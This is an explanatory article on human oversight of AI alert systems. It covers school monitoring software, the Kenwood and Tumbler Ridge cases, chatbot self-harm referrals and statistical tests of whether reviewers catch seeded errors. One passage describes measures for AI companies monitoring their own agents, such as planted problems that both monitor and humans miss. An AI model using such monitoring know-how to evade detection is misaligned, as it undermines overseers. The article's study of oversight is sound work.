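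The rule works only if another ten minutes of staff time is always available. If it selects 270 messages and staff can read 90, reviewing one message means leaving another unread, and the rule doesn't count what staff miss in the unread one. The school then has to rank the messages and stop when time runs out. The cutoff will move with the workload, so a message that would be read carefully in a quiet week may go unread during exams.

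According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of this research covers one model and one person, with the rule for assigning cases learned in advance from past decisions. Some recent work allows for limited staff time. The system in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) estimates how likely the model and each member of staff are to decide a particular case correctly, then assigns cases to get as many right as possible within everyone's workload limits. It can learn from records in which only one person judged each case, the kind most offices have.

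A school would struggle to use such a system for rare events. The system would need many worrying poems, and reliable information about which pupils were in danger, to learn that the counsellor judges such poems better than the deputy head does. Twenty real concerns a week, divided among several staff, would provide very little data.

The cost rule also depends on the model being calibrated, meaning that about one in 100 of the messages it rates at 1% are a real concern. If pupils adopt new slang for self-harm, the model might rate a group of messages at 0.1% when the true figure is 1%. The rule would then dismiss them all, and the school would be unlikely to notice because nobody would read them.

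### Fifty thousand messages a week

A small difference in a tool's accuracy can determine whether staff can cope. Suppose pupils in a school system send 50,000 messages a week, 20 of which are real concerns. With a looser threshold, the tool flags 90% of the real concerns (its sensitivity) and 0.5% of the harmless messages (its false-positive rate). With a stricter threshold, these figures fall to 70% and 0.1%.

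| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real concerns flagged | 18 | 14 |
| False alerts | About 250 | About 50 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 15 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Staff time, at 10 minutes an alert | 45 hours | 11 hours |
| Real concerns missed | 2 | 6 |

The looser threshold finds four more concerns for 34 more hours of work, or eight and a half hours each. A school that considers a missed concern as harmful as the loss of 100 hours of staff time should choose the looser threshold if it has enough staff. The work takes 45 hours a week, which is more than one counsellor with a spare afternoon each day can do.

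The table's figures also depend on staff reading the 268th alert as carefully as the first. Alert fatigue means that people pay less attention after repeated false alarms. Unlike automation bias, it develops because the tool is usually wrong. If staff notice every real concern flagged under the stricter threshold but miss more than four of the 18 flagged under the looser one, the looser threshold finds fewer concerns and takes four times as much staff time.

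One solution is a quick first look at each of the 268 alerts, which takes about four and a half hours at a minute each. If that removes two-thirds of the false alerts, about 100 alerts remain, and spending another nine minutes on each brings the total to about 20 hours. This works only if the first reader can dismiss false alerts without also dismissing real ones, which is hard to do in a minute with a message such as "I'm done with everything".

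A random sample helps much less here than it does in hiring. In the earlier hiring example, a sample of 200 rejected files would contain about five applicants who could do the job well. Under the looser threshold, only two of nearly 50,000 unflagged messages are real concerns, and staff would have to read about 25,000 to expect to find one. The school would do better to sample messages that scored just below the cutoff, although this would miss any concern that the tool had scored near zero.

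### What Gaggle's alerts turned out to be

Unusually, there are published figures for Lawrence to compare with the example. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, according to an Associated Press analysis that Lurye reports. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One student told Lurye that the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

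About one alert in three was therefore useful, which is far better than one in 15. This may be partly because people at Gaggle had already removed the obvious mistakes. Education Week (2021) reported that the company's trained reviewers decide which flagged items merit an alert. But "useful" here means only that the alert wasn't a "non-issue", which could include a pupil who only needed a chat. The figures also come from a single district and can't show how many concerns Gaggle missed. Companies don't disclose their false-alarm rates, so outsiders usually depend on a district that has kept count.

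Other districts' figures are hard to compare. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students, about a tenth of enrolment, in one year, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. A counsellor there welcomed even the false alarms as a chance to meet students. In Polk County, Florida, which has over 100,000 students, the school safety programme received only about 500 alerts in four years. In 72 cases, these led the authorities to have a child hospitalised for a mental health evaluation without consent. Polk's programme may have received only the most serious alerts, so the low total doesn't show that its software was more accurate.

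Without some kind of filter, staff would have far more cases to review. Lawrence ran its older keyword software alongside Gaggle for the first few weeks. The older system produced 546,572 detections, most of which the district said were false, while Gaggle produced 408, of which 188 became alerts. Staff still felt overwhelmed, because many had expected alerts only rarely.

Many suppliers leave all the sorting to the school. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, read the websites of 14 monitoring companies and found that only six reported having people who review automated alerts. They counted Gaggle as having no reviewers, contrary to the press reports, so the true number may be higher. Lawrence has since replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, which the study also counted as having no reviewers. Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle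 with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025) reports that the change saves about $38,700 a year, and that a district team manages the alerts and contacts schools as needed. If the study is right about ManagedMethods, part of the saving is work that the district now does itself.

Some alerts find children in danger. K-12 Dive reports that school staff and health workers told researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, about students at imminent risk of suicide whom no other programme would have identified. Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. But The Independent reports that no independent study has shown that such tools measurably reduce student suicides or violence. The interviews are good evidence that the tools sometimes help, but they can't establish how often, or whether the benefit outweighs the harm from false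 alarms.

### From the alert to the person

Buying a detector is often easier than deciding who will respond to it. *The use of smart surveillance technologies for suicide prevention in public spaces* surveyed UK professionals involved in this work. About 80% of the technology they had installed or planned was meant to prompt a human response. One respondent wrote that deciding who responds was "harder to organise than cameras".

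A school in England could write down its handoff for an urgent self-harm alert as follows. The times are only examples.

| Part of the handoff | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The designated safeguarding lead, and a named deputy |
| Deadline | Open the alert within 10 minutes and decide the next step within 30 |
| Outside working hours | A rota of trained staff, or a clear statement to families that nobody reads alerts at night |
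| Context | The message and those around it, the time, earlier concerns about the pupil and the reason for the flag |
| Acknowledgement | The recipient accepts the alert by name; otherwise it passes to the deputy, then the head |
| Cancellation | Only the lead or deputy can cancel; the alert itself then shows "cancelled" to everyone who received it |

In Lawrence, the main problem at first was with the staff who received the alerts. Administrators had attended a day of training, but the district had also put mental health staff on the contact lists without training them, and some did not know what the alerts were. State law also requires a parent's consent before a school gives a pupil a mental health evaluation, so a specialist who received a flag for suicidal thoughts could do little until someone reached the parents. Sending an alert to the person with the most expertise is not enough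 if somebody else has to act first.

The district also had no clear rule for nights and weekends. Many alerts arrived outside school hours, though only nine of the first 188 were urgent. The superintendent apologised to staff. Someone needs to be on duty for urgent alerts, but the rest can wait until the next working day. O'Daffer and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 companies monitor students around the clock, and ten offer to send after-hours alerts to chosen administrators.

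If nobody at the school is on duty, the police may have to follow up an alert. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that districts often rely on local police to check on students after hours. An officer can see the child in person, but doesn't know the child and may know little about the alert. Reason's *Does spying on laptops really prevent high school suicides* (2024) summarises a Missouri case in which a 16-year-old girl and her family said that police woke them in the middle of the night because of a poem. According to District Administration, RAND advises limiting police involvement and coordinating the response between counsellors, safety staff, IT staff and school leaders.

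Context can be lost before a case reaches the reviewer. Gaggle's software flagged work by students in a Lawrence photography class as containing nudity. By the time the principal's office called the students in, the system had deleted the photos from their accounts. Students who had backups on their own devices used them to show that it was a false alarm, which would have been much harder without a backup.

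Sending more context makes an alert easier to judge but exposes more of a pupil's private life. Gaggle's alerts link to screenshots that anyone with the link can open for 72 hours without logging in. The company told The Independent that emergency contacts need access without a login because they often receive alerts on their phones late at night. It introduced the 72-hour limit after records released to reporters exposed such screenshots. A login that staff can complete quickly on a phone would protect pupils better, if the school tests it before an emergency.

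### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps outside his school, although safety staff had cancelled the alert about him more than a quarter of an hour earlier. The alert came from Omnilert, software that searches the school system's camera images for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

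| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison reviewed it and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

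Trained people with authority to cancel the alert looked at the picture and reached the right answer within two minutes. The process failed at the next step, when the cancellation did not reach the principal in a form they noticed.

The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. Five school employees and ten police staff had received the alert. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation text. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed that the alert was no longer active only after speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

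Under the school system's rules, the principal had received the alert "for awareness purposes" and was supposed to take any concerns to the safety department. But someone who sees a possible gun at their own school and can't reach the person in charge will probably call the police, even if the alert assigned them no task.

The principal took seriously an alert that others had already dismissed, so fatigue does not explain what happened. Omnilert had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. Fatigue from so many alerts might have led the principal to ignore this one.

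The last handoff left out information that might have stopped the response. The first officer was responding to a report of a person with a weapon, which didn't mention that the alert came from software or that it had been cancelled. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also warned that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

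Four teenagers who were there sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Their lawyers' account, in Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, alleges that Omnilert's own human reviewers missed the error before the alert went to the school system. It also alleges that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert, which the officer forwarded. A screenshot doesn't update, so nobody who received it would have seen the cancellation. No court has ruled on these allegations.

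The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, hold training twice a year and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The school system accepted these recommendations and retrained its administrators. The plaintiffs' lawyers want changes that depend less on memory: the police dispatch system would log cancellations automatically, dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone, and responding officers would know that the call began with an AI alert. Those changes look more likely to work when an alert arrives in the evening and the person receiving it is frightened and was last trained months ago.

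Routing can't help when the tool sends no alert. ArcaMax reports that an Omnilert system failed to detect the gun in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, so there was no alert for anyone to validate or cancel.

### The account that OpenAI banned but did not report

In the Tumbler Ridge case, an alert reached human reviewers but never the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five children and a member of staff at a local school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

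O’Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, described the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. The account then went to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it to the police because it found no "credible and imminent planning". Its policy at the time required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others for a referral.

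About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who recommended a referral. The province cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

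Detection and the handoff to human reviewers both worked. The failure was in the decision to refer, and the remedy depends on its cause. If the reviewers applied the written threshold correctly, the threshold was too high for a user who talks about violence without giving a date or a target. If leaders overruled reviewers who thought the case met it, the people who had read the conversations lacked the authority to act on them. Outsiders can't yet tell which is closer to the truth. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

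OpenAI also did not follow up effectively. The ban dealt with the breach of its rules but not with the risk the person posed. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. A school that closes an alert by suspending a pupil's laptop could make the same mistake.

Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, according to DW. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI now uses more flexible referral criteria, under which a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The company would have referred the account under these criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and OpenAI promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police.

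The letter gives no estimate of how many other accounts the new criteria would refer. OpenAI had argued that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, and the Missouri case suggests this concern is reasonable. If a service with 500 million users wrongly referred one in a million of them each week, police would make 500 needless visits a week. The June 2025 decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because the reviewers had to compare that account with others that also mentioned violence, most of which were presumably never followed by an attack.

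### When a chatbot user may be at risk of self-harm

Large chatbot developers have been slower to send signs of self-harm to their own staff than threats against other people. According to OpenAI's description of its process, quoted in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), a small team trained on the company's usage policies reviews conversations containing threats to others and can ban accounts. OpenAI may tell the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat. When it published that description in August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

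The following month it introduced parental controls that include human review. If its systems detect possible self-harm by a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, a small trained team reviews the case and can alert the parent by email, text and phone notification. The alert therefore goes to a named person who knows the child. This doesn't help a teenager without a linked account, and it could make things worse for one whose parent is causing the distress.

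Other safeguards direct the user to help without passing the case to the developer's staff. In December 2025 Anthropic described a classifier in its Claude app that detects possible risk and displays a banner with crisis services. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol that includes referring users at risk to such services, but does not require an employee to read the conversation. Automatic referral is immediate and avoids sending police on false alarms, but the person in distress has to contact the service.

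Alongside, a wellbeing chatbot for schools, has a fuller process for alerting staff, described in *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*. Software screens everything a student types for signs of self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, abuse or harassment. If it finds any, the chatbot asks the student whether it has understood correctly. If the student says yes, they choose what is happening from a list. If the problem is serious, the chatbot asks how severe it is, directs the student to a 24-hour helpline and helps them write a safety plan. At the same time, school staff get an email and a text with what the student has said.

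If the student says no, a member of Alongside's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours. This is sensible because a student researching suicide for an essay can say so without triggering a call to the school, and a person still reviews the chat, only later. But a student in danger may also say no, perhaps for fear that the school will tell their parents, and could then wait up to a day before anyone reads the chat.

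## Testing whether reviewers catch the tool's errors

An override rate shows how often reviewers disagree with a tool, but not whether they disagree in the right cases. Suppose Anna and Ben each review 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and each overrides 50, a rate of 5%. Anna changes 45 wrong recommendations and 5 right ones, so her share of correct decisions rises from 90% to 94%. Ben changes 5 wrong ones and 45 right ones, so his share falls from 90% to 86%.

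Reviewers can't have caught more errors than the number of recommendations they overrode. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and staff override 1% of its recommendations, they miss at least nine in ten of its errors. But this check requires an estimate of how often the tool is wrong, which the override log doesn't contain.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they distinguish wrong recommendations from right ones, from their bias, which is how readily they override recommendations in general. An override rate combines the two. Both are calculated from the hit rate (the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer changes) and the false-alarm rate (the share of right ones they change).

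| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 45 of 100 (45%) | 5 of 900 (0.6%) | 940 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Ben | 5 of 100 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 860 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Cara | 80 of 100 (80%) | 52 of 900 (5.8%) | 928 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The formulas, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives them for tests of checking AI-assisted work, are:

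sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. Because z(100%) is infinite, small tests need a correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the total number of errors in the test, which turns 10 out of 10 into about 95%. In medicine, and in the earlier example of pupils' messages, "sensitivity" means the hit rate alone.

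Ben's sensitivity is zero because he changes the same share of right and wrong recommendations, as he would if he picked files at random. Cara is as good as Anna at telling right recommendations from wrong ones but overrides more readily. She corrects 35 more errors than Anna and introduces 47 more, so she is right slightly less often. A county might still prefer Cara if most of the errors she corrects would have left a child in danger.

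Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the theory to study people who oversee AI. They point out that it can cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. A reviewer who looks for unequal interview rates between groups will report different errors from one who looks for unequal scores between equally qualified people.

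Berger and colleagues applied the theory to their ten datasets, although they count following good advice as the "hit". They concluded that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong, and the remedy differed from task to task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%, so people would have done better simply by accepting more advice. In judging whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people could have improved a lot only by getting better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

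A manager who responds to a low hit rate by telling reviewers to be more sceptical changes the reviewers' bias, meaning how readily they override the tool. If Ben responded by overriding 20% of recommendations, still at random, he would correct 20 errors and make 180 new ones. His score would still improve on a test that counts only hits. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that people also lose marks for changing correct statements.

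### Practice files before launch

Before launch, an organisation can test reviewers on closed cases with identifying details removed. A panel that hasn't seen the tool's output agrees on the right answer for each case. The organisation then prepares a recommendation for each case, making a known number of them wrong.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) used a design that other organisations could copy. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI results the first time and saw sham AI results in the other sessions. Twelve of the sham results were deliberately wrong. Eight of these reported a problem that was absent, and four missed one that was present. Comparing each radiologist's answers to the same X-ray across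 sessions shows how wrong advice affects them.

An admissions office could have each reader assess half of the files with the tool and half without it, then swap the halves for other readers. It should compare the accuracy of the tool alone, readers alone and readers with the tool. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use "synergy" to mean that people and AI together outperform either alone. Few offices need synergy, but if readers do worse with the tool than without it, the only remaining reason to use it is to save time.

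Test reports should show the results for wrong recommendations separately, because a better average can hide them. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, AI help raised readers' overall accuracy score from 68.9% to 90.0%, but readers followed the AI 70% of the time when it missed an abnormality.

Practice errors should resemble the tool's real ones in kind and size. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that rates teaching videos, planted wrong ratings among the AI's output. Education experts caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two, so a test made up of glaring mistakes would overstate how well reviewers catch the tool's errors. The test should also include omissions. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, summarised in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors checking AI-drafted messages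 to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions, and a similar share of factual errors.

The ICO found that managers tend to give low scorers less attention, so the organiser should also report wrongly low and wrongly high scores separately. If reviewers catch all 15 undeserved high scores but only 9 of 15 undeserved low ones, the total of 24 out of 30 looks respectable, although six of the 15 wrongly rejected candidates stay rejected.

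### False threat images at airports

Airports test security screeners during live work with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the messages screeners then see. A message tells them that they have found a test image, or that they have missed one if they don't respond in time. If they report a threat where the software has not placed one, a different message appears, so they know to treat it as potentially real.

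Many countries require these tests. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an exam before returning to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

The tests address the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a threat fell from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rarer, people report fewer threats, real or imagined, and decide sooner that a bag is clear. Much of the effect is therefore a shift in bias towards judging bags clear.

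Test images may counteract this. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. Adding 50 test images with known targets, followed by feedback, improved detection in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. When students had to look for either a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the test images. Later experiments suggested the test images worked by making the target seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the gain.

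Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the remedy increased both hits and false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen.

A school employee who reads pupils' messages does work much like a baggage screener's, since real concerns are rare and most of the work is dismissing harmless items. Recruitment is less similar. A CV ranker may be wrong about one candidate in ten, which is not rare, and people agree more easily on whether an object is a gun than on whether a candidate deserves an interview. The airport evidence supports using seeded errors to measure reviewers and perhaps to keep them alert to rare dangers, but it gives little reason to expect that recruiters will become better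 judges of candidates. The result with the letters also suggests varying the errors, since a team tested only on misread grades may get better at spotting only those.

Unrealistic test cases are another problem. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 test images from their own airport, where screeners detected 88% of such images. After adjusting for how they sampled the images, the researchers found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes can pass the test without getting better at finding weapons. A fictional child-protection referral could be just as obviously fake if it gave no school, doctor or previous address for the family.

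Someone also has to collect the results. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2016 that airports had not been sending all their test results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. This limited what the security agency could learn from the tests.

### Seeding errors without harming anyone

Allegheny County's software fault was an unplanned test of this kind, and it involved real families. A planned test should avoid putting anyone at risk. An organisation needs at least these safeguards:

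- Use invented people or closed cases. Never put a false score on a live case about a child, an applicant or an employee.
- Stop the software from acting on a test case. It must not send a letter, book a visit, call the police or occupy a place in a ranking that a real applicant could have had.
- Give one person outside the review team the full list of test cases and the power to halt the test at any moment.
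- Tell reviewers in advance that tests take place, and reveal each one as soon as they have recorded a decision, before anyone else can act on it.
- Suspend testing when real cases are waiting too long.
- Keep test cases out of official statistics and out of the data that the developer uses to retrain the tool.

Even a harmless test takes reviewers' time. At 12 minutes a file, 30 seeded applications take six hours to read, and the office should add those hours to its staffing plan instead of cutting the time spent on real applicants.

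Staff may object to being tested. *Can radiologists learn from airport baggage screening* reports that research supports using fictional patients to counteract the prevalence effect, but that the idea is unpopular with academic radiologists. Staff are more likely to accept tests if the results lead to training rather than discipline. The results should also go to whoever designs the screen and sets the workload, since the design or the workload may be why reviewers miss errors.

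### Checks on ordinary cases after launch

Seeded errors cover only mistakes the organiser has thought of, but blind second readings can find others. Each month, the office picks decisions at random and gives the files to a reader who sees neither the tool's output nor the first reader's decision. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, recommends independent parallel assessments, which prevent the first judgement from influencing the second.

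Suppose an office rereads 200 files, and a panel settles any differences between the two readings and concludes that the tool was wrong about 20. If the first readers had corrected eight of those, they caught 40% of the tool's errors. The office can also use these files to calculate how often readers changed correct recommendations and how often the tool is wrong, which the override log doesn't record. At 12 minutes each, the second readings alone take 40 hours.

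The sample must include cases that the tool did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the use of AI to find mistakes in a US food-aid programme. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing flagged cases alone. When staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 27 met it, because the AI could not detect some kinds of error. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but staff who review only flagged cases will miss errors in the rest wherever such a tool is used.

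Random checks measure the review process but can't replace it, partly because they usually happen after the decision has taken effect, as the EDPS stresses.

Reading-time logs take less work. They can show, for example, that a reviewer rejected an applicant after eight seconds without opening a 600-word essay. A long time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the essay, since they may have been doing something else. The logs are most useful for finding patterns, such as decisions that get faster towards a deadline, or rejections that take a tenth of the time of acceptances.

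Comparing review times with whether reviewers catch seeded errors can show when their attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation-security research centre, describes a study in which screeners' detection of test images fell after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on. Reading files is a different task, so an office would need to look for its own pattern before deciding when reviewers should take breaks.

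The log should also record any target the reviewers were working to. The EDPS describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to benefit claimants. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because managers' targets rewarded volume. If tested individually, those employees might still have been able to recognise a wrong debt.

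### A drill from the alert to the response

When several people handle an urgent case in turn, the organisation has to test the whole process. At Kenwood High School, safety staff correctly cancelled the gun alert within two minutes, so they would have passed a test of their judgement alone.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes two measures for AI companies that monitor their own software agents, and a school can adapt both. The first is the share of planted problems that both the automated monitor and the human reviewers miss. The second is the time from the event to the remedy, split into the time from event to flag, flag to review, and review to action.

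A school could send a worrying message from an invented pupil's account at 9:40 p.m. and record when the software issues an alert, when someone opens it and when that person decides how to respond. The whole process can fail often even when no single step has an alarming failure rate. If the software flags 80% of such messages, staff open 90% of the alerts in time and they judge 85% of those correctly, the process works for only 61% of messages.

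Further drills should cover the likely breakdowns: the safeguarding lead is on leave, the parent's phone number is out of date, or the reviewer dismisses the alert. After a dismissal, the organiser should ask everyone who received the alert what their phone now shows.

Drills can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. The organiser should warn the police and any outside helpline in advance, and end the drill at the point where staff would contact them. The drill should also stop if a real alert arrives. If a drill could bring armed officers, every message and image should carry the word "drill" from the start, since a recipient may forward a screenshot. People will respond less naturally, but the organiser can still check the alert's route and timings.

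### How many seeded errors a test needs

If reviewers catch 24 of 30 seeded errors, their measured hit rate is 80%, but luck plays a large part in a test that small. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, is roughly 63% to 90%.

| Errors caught | Measured hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
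| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 240 of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

Comparing two review arrangements takes more seeded errors than testing one. An office needs about 80 under each arrangement to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 80% to 60%. Reviewers who catch all 30 seeded errors in a test could still be missing nearly one in ten errors over the long run.

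These intervals assume that the results are independent. Thirty results from six people who each judged the same five errors contain less information than results from 30 different errors, because one unusually obvious error adds six hits. A small test also can't rank staff. If one reader catches five out of five and another catches three, the difference could easily be chance, so it would be unfair to discipline anyone over it.

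A realistic test needs enough files to keep errors as rare as they are at work. If the tool is normally wrong about one file in ten, a test with 30 errors needs 300 files, which take 60 hours to read at 12 minutes each. Using 120 files instead reduces the reading to 24 hours, but one file in four will then contain an error, and reviewers may become more suspicious than they are at work. After launch, an office can spread seeded errors over several months and combine the results, as long as the tool and the team stay the same.

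### When nobody agrees on the right answer

In holistic admissions, where readers weigh an applicant's grades, essays and circumstances together, two experienced people can disagree about a file without either being wrong. This leaves no firm basis for calculating a hit rate for admissions decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) identifies the lack of a clear right answer as one of the main obstacles to testing human oversight.

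Some details in an applicant's file are either right or wrong. A tool can misread a grade, attach another applicant's summary, invent a prize or leave out a year spent caring for a parent. The office can insert such errors deliberately and count how many the readers catch, even if nobody can say whether the applicant should get a place.

The office can also measure how far the tool's score moves its readers. For each practice file, it randomly assigns readers to see a tool score of either 5 or 8. If the two groups' own scores differ by an average of 0.9 points, the tool has shifted readers by 30% of the 3-point gap. The office doesn't need to know the correct score to measure this influence. On live applications, an office could randomly show scores from two models that it has equal reason to trust, as Lee and colleagues did at the selective US university.

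Blind readings, done without seeing the tool's score, show how often readers agree on their own. If two blind readers agree on 70% of files, the office shouldn't expect a reader with the tool to match a blind reader much more often than that. If the match falls to 55%, the tool is probably changing readers' judgements. The changes could be improvements, so the office would have to discuss some of the files before deciding whether the tool is helping.

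Agreement among readers who all use the same tool is much weaker evidence. In the fetal ultrasound study, agreement rose from 26% to 72% with AI assistance. Accuracy rose too, but agreement would also have risen if everyone had followed the same bad advice.

If the office uses a panel's verdict as the right answer, it should check whether another reasonable way of deciding that answer would change the test result. *EduPanel* tested its findings against five ways of constructing the correct rating. An admissions office could compare the results using the panel's majority view and its average score, then repeat the comparison without the files that divided the panel most.

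### Reviewers who know they are being tested

Reviewers may behave differently in a test than in routine work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared two readings of the same 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. In routine screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had flagged 34% of the mammograms. In a study where cancer was common, other radiologists working without AI flagged 59%.

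The hit rate was higher in the study than in routine work (84% against 64%), but so was the false-alarm rate (33% against 4%). By the formula given earlier, sensitivity was about 1.4 in the study and 2.0 in routine work, so the radiologists in the study found more cancers because they flagged more cases overall, not because they read them better. The two groups were different people, so the test conditions may not explain the whole gap.

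A practice test therefore probably overstates the share of errors that reviewers catch in everyday work. Comparisons within a test are more reliable. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* notes that the extra cancers may have made readers more vigilant, but affected every arrangement alike. An office can use practice files to choose between two screen designs, and then use blind second readings of ordinary cases to find out how many errors get through.

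If the office tells staff that tests occur, but not when, their behaviour during tests will be closer to normal. The office can also compare reading times. If reviewers spend six minutes on seeded files and two on similar real ones, they have probably learned to recognise the tests.

### Records, warning signs and stopping rules

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, expects organisations to have a written test plan that sets out the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. They should also log the reasons for overrides, record what reviewers considered and report test results to senior management. The toolkit also suggests, as an option, "mystery shopping", in which someone gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their involvement is meaningful.

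Regulators' clearest warning sign is routine agreement with the tool. Binns and Gallo, in *Automated Decision Making*, a post for the ICO, wrote that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a tool's recommendation. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the tool and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its recommendations. The EDPS likewise treats Spanish police officers' 95% agreement with their tool as a reason to investigate, though the agreement might reflect justified trust.

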